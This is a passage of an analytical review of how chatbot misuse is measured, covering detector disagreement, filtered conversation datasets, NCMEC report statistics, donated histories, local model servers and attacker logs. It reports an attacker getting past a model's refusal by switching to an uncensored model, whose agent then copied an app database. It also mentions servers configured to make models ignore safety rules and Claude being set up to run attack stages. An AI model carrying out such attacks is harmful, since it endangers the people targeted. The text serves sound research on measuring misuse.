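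Two detectors can also flag similar numbers of messages but disagree about which ones, so a team's choice of detector determines which prompts reach its test set. In WildChat, at least one of the same two detectors flagged 10.46% of user turns. Yan and colleagues cite a rate of 6.05% for OpenAI's tool by itself. The remaining 4.41 percentage points must be turns that only Detoxify flagged, so a team relying on OpenAI's tool would have missed about two in five of the turns that either detector flagged.

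Labels affect measured failure rates just as much. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used one language model to judge whether other models' answers were harmful, and varied only the judge's instructions. Across 12 versions of the instructions, the harmful-response rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of that range, up to 20 percentage points, came from rewording instructions that were meant to be equivalent. *Safety-Flag* draws on seven benchmarks with different ideas of what is unsafe, and keeps each benchmark's own labels instead of imposing a single policy. This is honest, but "unsafe" then changes meaning from one part of the test to the next.

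### Conversations removed before release

Classifiers can also determine which conversations outsiders get to read. The latest large release of WildChat began with 4,804,190 conversations. Removing every conversation that OpenAI's tool had flagged for sexual content involving minors left 4,743,336, which make up *WildChat-4.8M-Full*. That version is available only on request, and applicants who give a reason as vague as "for research purposes" are turned down. The public version, *WildChat-4.8M*, also excludes every conversation in which either detector had flagged a message, which leaves 3,199,860.

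The second step removed about 1.54 million conversations, nearly a third of the total. One flagged message is enough to remove a whole conversation, so long conversations were presumably more likely to be removed. There are good reasons for the removals, probably including legal ones for child abuse material, but they changed the record without any change in the people who typed the prompts.

The public version is therefore a poor place to look for misuse, because any that remains is what both detectors missed. The bond letter would probably still be there. A researcher who collects flagged prompts from the full version instead gets the crude threats but misses the bond letter.

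The removals would also distort the calculation that Yu and colleagues propose, which multiplies failure rates by prevalence. Hateful prompts would be very rare in the public version because the detectors had removed most of them, so a model that often complied with such prompts would look almost harmless.

Some compilers have responded by keeping everything. *sharetrawl* (2026), which extends ShareChat to 244,484 publicly shared conversations, includes toxic output on the grounds that other public datasets often redact it. This avoids redaction, but the dataset still contains only conversations that users chose to share.

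### A million reports from one company

A striking recent case of recording bias concerns child sexual abuse material. American companies must report any they find to the CyberTipline, a national clearing house run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC received 67,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2024, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. This more than twentyfold rise in reports does not by itself show that the problem grew as much.

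Most of the reports came from Amazon, which was scanning images and videos from the public web before using them to train its models. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon (2026) put the number at 1,098,047, or roughly 73% of the year's AI-linked reports. Its staff later reviewed them, confirmed 4,376, and retracted the other 99.60% as false positives. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had deliberately set its scanner to be over-inclusive, in an article reprinted by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). None of Amazon's reports concerned anything a user had typed into a model, and Amazon said that none involved AI-generated material.

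The reporting form made the confusion almost inevitable. According to Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, it had a single checkbox marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for newly generated images, for text prompts that asked for such images, and for old photographs found in training data. When the half-year total of 485,000 reports, 380,000 of them from Amazon, came out in July 2025, *The New York Times* took it as evidence of a surge in AI-made images.

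Without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain for 2025. This is still six times the 2024 total, and possibly more, because Amazon's AI division had filed 30,759 reports in 2024 too. If all of those were among the 67,000, the rise among other companies was about elevenfold. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) divides most of the remainder as follows:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
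|---|---|
| Altering abuse files with AI tools, without prompts | over 145,000 |
| Trying to generate material from uploaded images and text prompts | over 30,000 |
| Abuse material in training data (excluding Amazon's) | over 12,000 |
| Generating or possessing AI-made material | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | about 3,000 |
| Not enough information to tell | over 133,000 |

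In January 2026, before NCMEC published this breakdown, Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. This conclusion is right about the headline figure and fits the 7,000 reports in the fourth row. It is harder to accept for misuse more broadly, since over 182,000 reports concerned people who possessed, made or tried to make such material.

The rise from 67,000 to 1.5 million mainly reflects one company starting to scan on a huge scale. Misuse may also have risen sharply, but the totals don't show by how much, because companies may have been looking harder too. Changes in reporting can have a large effect on such totals. Platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, and NCMEC attributes the increase to a new law that made such reports compulsory.

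### What a test of flagged prompts rewards

All of this affects the scores that models get. Suppose 1,000 fraudulent prompts reach a chatbot, and its classifier flags the 200 most blatant. An evaluator turns those 200 into a test set and tries two models on it:

| | Refuses blatant prompts | Refuses subtle prompts | Score on the test set | Refusals across all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 10% | 95% | 27% |
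| Model B | 85% | 40% | 85% | 49% |

Model A scores higher than Model B on the test set but is much worse at refusing fraud. The evaluator could not notice this because the set omits the 800 prompts on which Model B does better. If the developer also trained Model A on the old classifier's flags, the high score is even less informative, since the model has in effect learned to imitate the classifier used to select the prompts.

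If the classifier is still running and the provider blocks the prompts it flags, the provider already has some protection against those 200, whatever the model does. The model's own refusal is the main defence against the subtle prompts that get past the classifier, but the test set contains none of these.

The size of the effect depends on how much the classifier misses. The scorer that Lin and colleagues used for ToxicChat missed very little in their trial, but they were looking for toxic language, which it was built to find. Such a scorer would probably be much worse at detecting fraud.

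### Searching is not counting

An enforcement team could fairly object that it never set out to measure how common misuse is. If one conversation in 100,000 involves serious misuse, a reviewer who read 500 random conversations a day would find a case about every 200 days. Reviewing conversations flagged by classifiers or tips is a far better use of the reviewer's time, and banning a dangerous account does some good even if the account is not typical. Guru and colleagues designed their risk score to pick out the users who most deserve defenders' attention. A test set built from such cases is a reasonable way to look for a model's worst failures.

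The objection no longer holds when someone draws percentages or trends from the same record. Guru and colleagues do this when they conclude that the population of AI-enabled attackers is growing and moving towards riskier activity. They may be right, but their claim is about attackers in general, so they need some assurance that detection stayed about the same.

Recording bias can also make severe cases harder to find. The highest-risk user in Anthropic's data, an espionage group it calls GTG-1002, used 30 techniques from the catalogue. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar totals, and several low-risk ones used more. The group stood out because it had set up Claude to carry out many stages of an attack by itself, and the catalogue has no entry for that. A team that only counted catalogued techniques could have ranked GTG-1002 alongside much less dangerous users.

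## Shared and consented prompts compared with private conversations

Researchers can only study prompts from people whose conversations they can access, and this selection happens before a classifier or reviewer can distort the record. Each public collection of chatbot conversations got its users in a different way. Some people gave up their privacy for free access, some posted a link to a chat, and some sold researchers their whole chat history.

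How the prompts were collected matters because people may type different things when they know strangers will read them, and because people who agree to share their conversations may be unusual. Toxicity rates in the public collections differ by about a factor of two, and the kinds of harmful material differ by much more. None of the collections is a good substitute for private conversations, and the size and direction of the error from using them that way probably depend on the kind of misuse.

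### How researchers came to see the conversations

WildChat's users knew from the start that others might read their chats. Zhao and colleagues put two chatbots, one using GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models. Visitors needed no account, but they had to accept a data-collection agreement and confirm a second message. About a quarter of the users' internet addresses were in Russia or China. Ai2, the research institute behind WildChat, warns that Hugging Face mainly attracts developers and other people connected to IT.

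*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents a million conversations collected between April and August 2023 from a website for comparing models. Visitors could chat with a single model or put the same question to two side by side, sometimes without knowing which two. The site was free and required no registration, and visitors consented by accepting its terms of use. It offered 25 models, but nearly half of the conversations were with the default, a version of Vicuna. People who come to compare chatbots probably write more prompts meant to make a model fail than people who want help with a task.

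ShareChat's users typed on the companies' own services and later made their conversations public by creating a link. Yan and colleagues found these links mainly through the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages. *sharetrawl* covers four more services and also searches code repositories, forums and social media.

In data donation, researchers first recruit people and then collect their conversations. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. The donors used their right of access under European data protection law to obtain their chat histories, and received $5 for sharing the conversations. The dataset, InVivoGPT, contains 825,672 turns, each made up of a prompt and its reply. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used a similar design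 with 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, recruited through Clickworker, a site for small paid online tasks.

| Collection | Did users expect researchers to read the chat when they typed it? | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | Yes, after two consent screens | 1,039,785 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Yes, if they read the terms of use | 1,000,000 |
| ShareChat | Probably not, but they later made a link | 142,808 |
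| *sharetrawl* | Probably not, but they later made a link | 244,484 |
| InVivoGPT | Mostly not, but they later sold their history | 138,231 |
| Four-country donations | Mostly not, but they later sold their history | 202,590 |

### Toxicity in the three public logs

Zhao and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat and 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Yan and colleagues found 2.9% in ShareChat and concluded that shared conversations are less toxic than those in the older collections.

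The comparison with LMSYS is weak because the 3.08% comes from a random sample of only 1,000 examples. If each example was a conversation of about two turns, random error alone could easily move the figure by three-quarters of a percentage point either way. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) instead used the moderation labels supplied with the full dataset, which flagged 3.65% of about 1.5 million English user turns.

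It is also unclear whether all these figures come from the same version of the tool. Zhao and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both refer to it only as the OpenAI Moderation API, but OpenAI has changed the model behind it. Zheng and colleagues mention a new version from August 2023, which caught some toxic messages that the previous one missed. ShareChat includes conversations from as late as October 2025, well over a year after the first WildChat release, so the two teams probably used different versions.

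Both teams also ran a second detector, Detoxify, with the same threshold. It flagged 8.12% of user turns in WildChat and 4.1% in ShareChat, again a twofold gap, so a change in OpenAI's tool is unlikely to explain most of the difference between these two collections. The smaller gap between LMSYS and ShareChat could easily be an artefact.

Whether WildChat or LMSYS has the higher rate of flagged turns depends on whether sexual content counts. In WildChat, 88.51% of flagged turns were sexual, so only about 0.7% of all user turns were flagged only for other reasons. In the English part of LMSYS, 2.58% of user turns were sexual and about 1.1% were flagged only for other reasons, so LMSYS has the higher rate once sexual content is excluded. This reversal is not certain, because the languages differ and the versions of the flagging tool may too, but WildChat's higher toxicity rate clearly comes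 from sexual material.

Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, used a language model to classify 573,453 English conversations from WildChat. The model labelled 10% of them sexually explicit, and about nine in ten of those were also fiction. Fiction of all kinds made up 34% of conversations, but only 7.1% when the researchers counted one conversation per user. Among users who asked for fiction, 2% accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations.

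An evaluator who picks flagged WildChat prompts at random would therefore mostly test how a model responds to erotica, much of it probably from a small group of very persistent users.

### What people choose to make public

The flagged rates for *sharetrawl* (6.15% of conversations) and WildChat (6.05% of user turns) are similar only by coincidence. *sharetrawl* uses language models to score whole conversations, including the chatbot's replies, on a harm scale from 0 to 100. OpenAI's tool flagged 2.79% of the individual *sharetrawl* messages it had scored, although it had not yet covered the whole collection.

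The flagged conversations also differ in content. Of the 14,998 in *sharetrawl*, 84% are labelled "misinformation", 45% "deception", 27% "defamation" and only 13% "sexual". A conversation can have several labels.

Part of the contrast with WildChat arises because OpenAI's moderation tool has no category for misinformation. The *sharetrawl* labels also don't show who was at fault. If a chatbot invents a court case and the user believes it, the conversation may count as misinformation even though the user did nothing wrong.

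But people do seem more likely to share some kinds of conversation than others. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) applied one classifier to all three older collections and found political content in 3.3% of WildChat conversations, 3.9% of LMSYS conversations and 18.7% of ShareChat conversations. The gap was nearly as large among conversations with a single user message (2.6%, 2.9% and 16.3%), so it isn't explained by ShareChat's conversations being longer, even though longer conversations are more likely to touch on politics.

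Users were also more opinionated in the conversations they shared. Of the political conversations, 27.8% in ShareChat contained an explicit stance from the user, compared with 8.2% in WildChat. Multiplied by the proportion of conversations that were political, this means that users expressed political opinions in about 5.2% of all ShareChat conversations and 0.3% of WildChat's, a gap of almost twentyfold. People have more reason to post a conversation in which a chatbot agreed with them about an election than one in which it translated a tax form. This may explain some of the misinformation in *sharetrawl*, whose documentation warns that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous".

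The rate also varies a great deal between services:

| Service | Conversations scored | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 80,196 | 10.37% |
| Kimi | 989 | 9.20% |
| DeepSeek | 1,100 | 8.73% |
| Claude | 7,847 | 7.31% |
| Qwen | 1,148 | 4.97% |
| ChatGPT | 114,008 | 4.13% |
| Manus | 2,122 | 4.05% |
| Gemini | 18,925 | 3.49% |
| Perplexity | 17,662 | 2.28% |

Grok accounts for a third of the scored conversations but more than half of the flagged ones, so the overall rate depends heavily on how many Grok links the collectors found. If the mix of services matched ShareChat's, where Grok makes up a tenth of conversations, the rates in the table would give an overall rate of about 4.5% instead of 6.15%.

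The table covers only shared conversations, so it can't rank services by how much misuse they attract. Grok, for example, is part of the social network X, where people may be especially likely to post a chatbot's answer in the middle of an argument. Its private conversations could have a much lower rate, and shared links can't show whether they do.

### Brief visits and long histories

WildChat contains very little data on what the same person does over time. Karnam and colleagues calculated that nearly 95% of the users in its largest release had only one conversation. The average conversation had 1.7 turns, compared with 6.0 in the donated histories they studied.

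Both comparisons overstate the difference, because donors had to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded casual users. Only 837 WildChat users met the same conditions, and a random 300 of them averaged 2.6 turns per conversation. The fairer comparison is between the donors' 6.0 turns and these users' 2.6, which is still a large gap.

The 95% is also a share of internet addresses, not of people. Someone who visits from home, work and a phone may count as three users with one conversation each. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that later parts of WildChat contain huge spikes of prompts with identical templates, for tasks such as translation. These prompts look automated. Many new addresses appeared during the spikes, so some of the one-time "users" may be software.

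The same templates affect toxicity rates. If a script adds a million harmless translation requests to a log, the share of toxic prompts falls even though users' behavior hasn't changed. This is one reason to be careful with trends in WildChat, and with any prevalence figure reported without the months it covers.

Misuse like a month-long romance scam is hard to find in a log of brief visits. If the scammer's IP address changes, the scammer appears in the log as several unrelated users, and a researcher would see only a few affectionate messages with no sign of fraud.

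Conversation length also affects the measured rate of harm when researchers count conversations instead of turns. If each turn had an independent 3% chance of being flagged, about 5% of conversations with 1.7 turns would have at least one flagged turn, compared with about 17% of conversations with six turns. Donated histories would then look more than three times as toxic, even though the rate per turn was the same. Real turns are not independent, so the true effect is probably smaller.

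### Being watched and being anonymous

Yan et al. and Karnam et al. both stress the observer effect, in which people behave differently, and usually more respectably, because they know someone is watching. By this argument, WildChat should contain less misuse than private traffic. Ai2 raises the opposite concern, that WildChat's anonymity may encourage conversations people would avoid on a service that requires registration.

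Gupta and colleagues add that WildChat was free and didn't have the usual limits on individual use. They suggest it may have attracted people on low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to push the model into producing explicit or prohibited content. Only the last group would obviously raise the toxicity rate.

Both effects can operate at once. Let $r$ be the rate of some behaviour in private use, $a$ the factor by which anonymity and free access raise it, and $w$ the factor by which being watched lowers it. The rate in the public log is then

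$$r_{\text{public}} = r \times a \times w$$

Suppose the private rate is 2% and the public rate is 6%. Anonymity might have tripled the rate while being watched had no effect ($a = 3$, $w = 1$), or anonymity might have raised it sixfold while being watched halved it ($a = 6$, $w = 0.5$). The log looks the same in both cases. An experiment could separate the two factors, for example by showing a more prominent privacy warning to a random half of visitors, but everyone on WildChat went through the same consent process.

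Even the combined effect is hard to measure, because it requires comparison with how often a behaviour occurs in private conversations. The existing data are more informative about some behaviours than others.

Users might swear less in WildChat and LMSYS than in private because they know they are being observed, or more because they are anonymous. Embarrassment is probably a weak deterrent, since nobody can connect the words to a name. Zeng and colleagues searched the English LMSYS conversations for a list of profane expressions and found matches in 0.79% of user turns. In a sample they checked, only 11.5% of the matches were users swearing at the chatbot, which suggests a true rate nearer 0.09%. No comparable count exists for private conversations, so neither possibility has been properly tested.

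For sexual content, indirect evidence suggests that anonymity had more influence than the knowledge that others might read the conversations. WildChat told its visitors twice that others might see their data, yet a tenth of its English conversations were sexually explicit. If the warnings deterred many people from writing erotica, the site's appeal must have outweighed that effect.

ShareChat's lower toxicity rate could mean that anonymity attracts erotica to WildChat, or that people write just as much erotica on ChatGPT but don't post links to it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a rate from private accounts, which is missing. Gupta and colleagues point out that usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content, and doubt that this reflects what users do.

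Hicke and Tomlinson made the closest comparison with private conversations, using Microsoft's logs of Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine. Among the least active users, creative writing was the subject of 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot, while programming was the subject of 14.5% and 5.1%. WildChat's overall mix of subjects was most similar to that of Copilot's heaviest users. This is good evidence that WildChat attracted unusual users, but some of the difference must come from the products, since people go to a search engine to look things up. The share of creative writing is also a very rough measure of the share of erotica.

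A fraudster whose prompts are logged risks more than embarrassment, because the log could become evidence and the operator has announced that it may publish it. A careful fraudster would go elsewhere, perhaps to a paid account under a false name or a model on their own computer, but a careless one might like the free access and lack of registration and might never read the notice. Serious fraudsters seem more likely to go elsewhere, but that is a guess about their motives.

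The data can't show whether frauds like the bond letter in the log are equally common in WildChat and in private conversations, because nobody knows the rate in either. In *sharetrawl*, 2.8% of scored conversations are labeled "deception", but a language model assigned the label from the text alone, so it probably missed such letters.

On balance, shared prompts may therefore overstate some kinds of behaviour and understate others. WildChat probably overstates the share of sexual requests and may well understate the share of serious fraud. If so, applying a single correction factor to all "public" prompts would make at least one of those estimates worse.

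### Who comes to which model

Selection is easier to isolate in the LMSYS data, because every visitor had the same website, price and terms of use. Zeng and colleagues compared 24 of its models by the share of conversations in which OpenAI's tool flagged a user for harassment or hate. The share ranged from 0.54% for Claude 1 to 7.21% for FastChat-T5, a small open model.

Most of the variation between models must come from who chose each model or what they had already decided to type, rather than from annoyance at bad models. The researchers separated users' opening messages, typed before the model had responded, from later ones. The rate varied 36-fold between models in opening messages and about sevenfold in later ones. Some of the 36-fold range came from people repeatedly pasting the same prompt, but a 15-fold range remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

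Comparing models on the prompts each one received can be misleading because their users differ. If 7% of one model's users make abusive requests and 0.5% of another's do, the first will produce more harmful replies even if both models refuse the same share of abusive requests. Giving every model the same prompts avoids this problem, but evaluators still have to decide whose users should supply them.

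Anonymity alone doesn't determine how people behave, since all 24 models had anonymous users and their rates still differed by a factor of 13. A model's reputation also matters, especially if people have heard that it has few safeguards. Zeng and colleagues say their rates describe a site for evaluating models and are not base rates for chatbots in general.

### Why donated histories don't settle it

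Donated chat histories seem to solve the problem of the observer effect. Karnam and colleagues began collecting histories in July 2025, but the conversations go back to December 2022. Most donors therefore typed most of their prompts before they had heard of the study, so it can't have influenced those prompts.

Donating past conversations removes the influence of observation on what people type, but lets them choose afterwards what researchers see. The donors knew about the study when they decided whether to take part, and someone whose history includes a plan to defraud pensioners has a strong reason to turn down $5 for it. A donor could also delete a few conversations before requesting the export, and the researchers would be unlikely to notice.

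That choice probably matters less for ordinary use than for misuse. Donors do reveal sensitive things. Health was the most common topic in InVivoGPT, at 10.1% of conversations, and mental health accounted for another 5.7%. This is reassuring for a study of how people seek advice, but it is weak evidence that donors would share conversations about crime, since a person willing to sell a researcher their health questions may still withhold evidence that could send them to prison.

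Fraud does appear in the four-country study, but from the apparent victim's side. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe, for example, a Nigerian user who had paid an online seller a large sum, heard nothing more, and asked ChatGPT what to do. Unlike someone who commits fraud, an apparent victim has no reason to hide the conversation.

The samples are also small for detecting rare behaviour. If one ChatGPT user in 1,000 attempted serious misuse and donors were a random selection of users, a sample of 300 donors would have a 26% chance of including at least one such person, and a sample of 1,252 would have a 71% chance. If these people were a tenth as willing to donate as everyone else, the chances would fall to about 3% and 12%. Finding no serious misuse in a donated dataset would then be weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

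The two studies classified topics, purposes and the ways people relate to the chatbot. They did not set out to measure misuse, so there is no toxicity rate for donated conversations to compare with WildChat's 6.05%. Running the same moderation tool on the donated text could produce one. This would be worth doing for swearing and sexual content, which donors have less reason to withhold, although the result would still describe people who do paid online tasks. Two-thirds of the donors in the four-country study were men, and the median age of donors in Pakistan was 24.

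Outside evaluators can't freely turn these histories into test sets either. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella decided not to publish the text, although WildChat had published its own, because a history covering several years of someone's life can identify them even without a name. They released labels for each conversation and will let academics apply for access to part of the text. Karnam and colleagues plan to delete the histories they collected within three years of finishing the research.

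### Conversations exposed by accident

Conversations that become public by accident avoid some of these problems, because the user did not expect an audience or choose which chats to show. In 2025, search engines listed many ChatGPT and Grok conversations that users had created share links for, apparently often without realising that strangers might find them. Nobody seems to have published a misuse rate for those conversations alone.

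*sharetrawl* probably contains some conversations whose links were never posted publicly. Its collectors find links in public posts, web archives and the records of services that scan URLs for security threats. A link sent to one colleague could turn up in those records. The dataset records the source of most links, so a researcher could compare conversations that people posted openly with those found only through a scan. If the second group contained less politics and more erotica, that would suggest how much deliberate public sharing changes the mix of topics. According to the documentation, however, some sources supplied too few links to calculate a reliable rate.

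Conversations exposed accidentally through shared links are not a random sample of private conversations, because users had some reason to create the links. A leak of a company's whole database would avoid this selection, and the text would be as candid as other private conversations. But it would cover only one service's customers, and researchers would be using conversations that nobody had agreed to release.

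## Misuse that prompt logs do not reveal

Even a leak of one company's whole database would leave much of the misuse hidden. Suppose a romance scammer wants a language model to write affectionate good-morning messages to a widow he has never met. If he uses an ordinary chatbot account, a reviewer might read the request and not recognize it as misuse. If he uses a business account or his own software to send the request, the conversation exists but is probably outside the data that researchers sample. If he runs a model on his own computer, no provider has a record of it.

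The widow loses the same money each time, but each kind of concealment needs a different remedy, and collecting more prompts from the same source fixes none of them.

### A harmful purpose outside the text

Romance scams are a good test of what a reader can learn from the text of prompts alone. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of operations that spend weeks building a friendship or romance with victims before steering them towards fake cryptocurrency investments. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust, and nearly all of that work is conversation. The interviews showed that scam organisations already used language models widely.

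The researchers also ran Llama Guard 3, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool on romance-baiting dialogues. The three moderation tools flagged 0.0% of them. At that rate, a larger sample of such conversations would not produce more flags.

Perspective and OpenAI's tool helped label ToxicChat and WildChat, so the scammer's request would probably be labeled harmless in those datasets. A model that refused to write to the widow would then lose a point for an unnecessary refusal.

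The tools miss these messages because they are built to detect things like hate and threats, and the messages contain neither. A human reader might do little better, since a shy man who really was courting a widow could send the same request.

More context about the same account could help, though. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues about scripts, invented biographies and operators who handled dozens of victims at once. Forty conversations from one account in the voice of a successful woman in the beauty industry, each addressed to a different man, would look very odd, even if any one of them would be unremarkable. To notice this pattern, a researcher needs an account's full history more than a larger sample of opening messages. WildChat rarely has this history because most of its users appear only once. Payment records or a victim's complaint would be even stronger evidence, but prompt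 logs contain neither.

### Conversations outside the collected stream

If a scammer uses a private mode, a business account or the API, the provider may well hold the text, but a study will miss it if the researchers exclude that traffic. OpenAI's forecasting study, for example, left out all three. A larger sample of the remaining traffic would not capture these prompts. Researchers would have to add the excluded traffic, which is possible only if the provider keeps the text and is allowed to read it.

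Most business customers presumably don't misuse AI models, but a test set that leaves out business accounts to protect them also leaves out any attackers using those accounts. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that some attackers appeared to be using companies' compromised accounts and API tokens instead of paying for their own. If the provider does count this misuse, it may attribute it to the company whose account was compromised.

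### Models on the user's own machine

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download a model and run it privately. No sample of a provider's logs contains conversations with these private copies.

For *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) read 163 threads from 21 cybercrime forums, posted between January and July 2025. Contributors liked open models mainly because they seemed to have fewer restrictions and because running one at home kept prompts away from a provider. Experienced users assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their services and cooperate with the police.

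Others thought local models were a waste of time. One contributor wrote that a hobbyist's machine would never deliver "even 1% of the speed, power and depth" of a commercial service. In mid-2025 an offender therefore had to choose between privacy and quality. Open-weight models have improved since then, so the choice has probably become easier.

The study can't show how many offenders chose private models. ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 threads about legally available tools and DeepSeek in 17, but a mention of DeepSeek doesn't show whether anyone used it, or whether they used it through a website or on their own machine. Dupont and colleagues also warn that some contributors were probably undercover analysts, and that offenders keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves. The researchers left out threads about pornography and non-consensual sexual images, which made sense for a study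 of how innovations spread among cybercriminals but excludes a kind of misuse for which private models may matter a great deal.

Several teams have tried to count the machines instead. Most have looked for Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, which by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Some owners open it to the internet, often by mistake, which lets scanners find it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned for such servers every day for a year, up to February 2026. They found 152,137 addresses, but only about 13,250 on an average day. More than a quarter of the addresses were each seen on only one day. The daily count grew by 53% over the year.

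*Silent Brothers*, a survey by the security firm SentinelOne's research group, SentinelLABS, and the scanning company Censys, has a similar total of 175,108 servers in 130 countries over 293 days. At least 201 of them, about one in 900, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. This count is a lower bound because the scan could read only the instructions that servers disclosed.

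Neither survey recorded what anyone typed, so a server with its safety instructions removed might belong to a fraudster or to someone who writes horror stories. The model that Xu and colleagues found most often, smollm2:135m, is a 271-megabyte download, and a language model that small is unlikely to be much use to a serious criminal. The surveys also miss every machine whose owner configured it properly. A scammer who runs a model at home for privacy is unlikely to leave it open to strangers, so the servers most relevant to misuse are probably the hardest to find.

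A third design records prompts, but from the wrong people. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four online decoys that imitated open Ollama servers, and logged 290,887 interactions in 84 days. Nearly four in five were only requests for details such as which models were available. Most of the about 56,000 requests to run a model were trivial checks such as "What is 7 multiplied by 8?", and only 19 were toxic, such as requests for instructions to make illegal drugs.

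The decoy logs do not establish that people rarely misuse local models. The decoys had no model behind them and gave simple canned answers, so a visitor with a real task would soon have left. More importantly, the visitors were strangers testing somebody else's server, whereas people who run a model on their own computer have no reason to send their prompts to a decoy.

### What a larger sample changes

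An invented example shows how the three kinds of concealment combine. Suppose romance scammers hold 1,000 conversations with language models in a month: 200 on their own machines, 500 through business accounts, private modes and the API, and 300 in the stream that a research team can sample. If the team's filter catches one romance scam in 50, a generous rate given the results above, the team would find about six of the 1,000 conversations even if it searched the whole stream.

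| What the team does | Scam conversations it collects | Scams it expects to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Samples a tenth of its stream | 30 | 0.6 |
| Takes the whole stream | 300 | 6 |
| Adds business, private-mode and API traffic | 800 | 16 |
| Takes its original stream and recognises every scam | 300 | 300 |

Taking the whole stream removes most of the luck. The team has a 55% chance of recognising none of the scam conversations if there are 30, and about a 0.2% chance if there are 300. But it still recognises only 0.6% of the scams that took place, and it cannot tell from its data that the figure is so low.

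The last row assumes a perfect reviewer, and no real reviewer is perfect. Still, the comparison suggests that a team worried about romance scams would gain more from recognising them better than from wider access. For crude threats, which filters catch easily, wider access could help more. No row includes the 200 conversations on private machines.

### Logs from attackers' machines

The closest thing to recovered evidence of hidden misuse came out in August 2026. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini store prompt logs on the user's computer. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected logs and related files that attackers had accidentally exposed online. The attackers did not write these prompts for an audience or choose to donate them, and no provider's classifier selected them.

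Talos sorted what it found into three categories. In the first, people used AI to write malicious software. One of them, who had little grasp of programming, wanted a tool for flooding targets with traffic and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. In the second, people used AI to scale up criminal operations, for example by building a chatbot to cheat cryptocurrency owners. In the third, people used it to search for software vulnerabilities, often for the rewards that companies pay for reporting them.

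Much of the vulnerability research may not be misuse. One workspace concerned a real reward programme and listed which systems the researcher was allowed to test, and Talos thought it legitimate. In other cases Talos couldn't tell whether a person was working for a client. Intent was sometimes unclear even though Talos had the prompts and often the surrounding files, which is far more than a WildChat labeller has.

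In other cases, reviewers needed evidence from outside the prompts to identify likely misuse. One operator used AI to build a system for mailing tens of millions of people, and described them as former users of the operator's website. Talos doubted this because the data files had other companies' names on them, and because people had complained between 2009 and 2011 that the same site harvested their contacts. Those complaints are on old forums and blogs, so a reviewer who saw only the conversation would have missed them.

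Talos's main finding about the attackers is that AI helped them roughly in proportion to their existing skill. Novices got programs that worked in a limited way but could not improve them. The bulk mailer, who understood email but not programming, got a large system that failed a standard authentication check throughout the logged period. Skilled users built far more effective tools, including pipelines for finding previously unknown vulnerabilities. A count of prompts might still give novices more weight than skilled users, because novices had to ask for so many repairs.

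Talos also describes a Spanish-speaking attacker who wanted to find weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The first model refused, so the attacker switched to an uncensored model, one without the usual safety training or restrictions, and it did the work. In at least one case, the attacker's AI agent then copied an app's database, with records of over 1,300 users.

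The first provider's log would presumably end in refusals, so Yu and colleagues' calculation would count the episode as attempted misuse that the model prevented. The model would have refused, but its refusals would not have prevented the harm, because the user moved to another provider. If such moves are common, a provider that makes its model stricter could see recorded failures fall while the misuse continues elsewhere. Talos reports seeing such a move "in one instance", which is evidence that it happens but not of how often.

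The same caution applies to the rest of the analysis. Talos calls its corpus "significant" but doesn't give the number of logs or attackers, or say how many fell into each category. It chose its cases to show the breadth of what it found. Cisco also sells security products, so it has some interest in making the threat look frightening.

How Talos found the logs matters even more, because attackers who leave their files open to the internet are careless, and careful ones may differ in skill, targets and choice of model. The logs come largely from coding assistants, so they contain a lot of programming and would probably miss a romance scammer who uses a chatbot in a browser. Axios reports that the attackers mostly used closed models, which only the provider can run. But Talos searched for traces left by cloud-based assistants, so it was most likely to find people who used closed models.

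A much larger study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. It found little disruption from AI so far. The main effects were in areas that criminals had already automated heavily, such as social media bots, search-engine fraud and some romance scams. Low-skilled offenders got little out of AI coding tools because ready-made scripts served them better.

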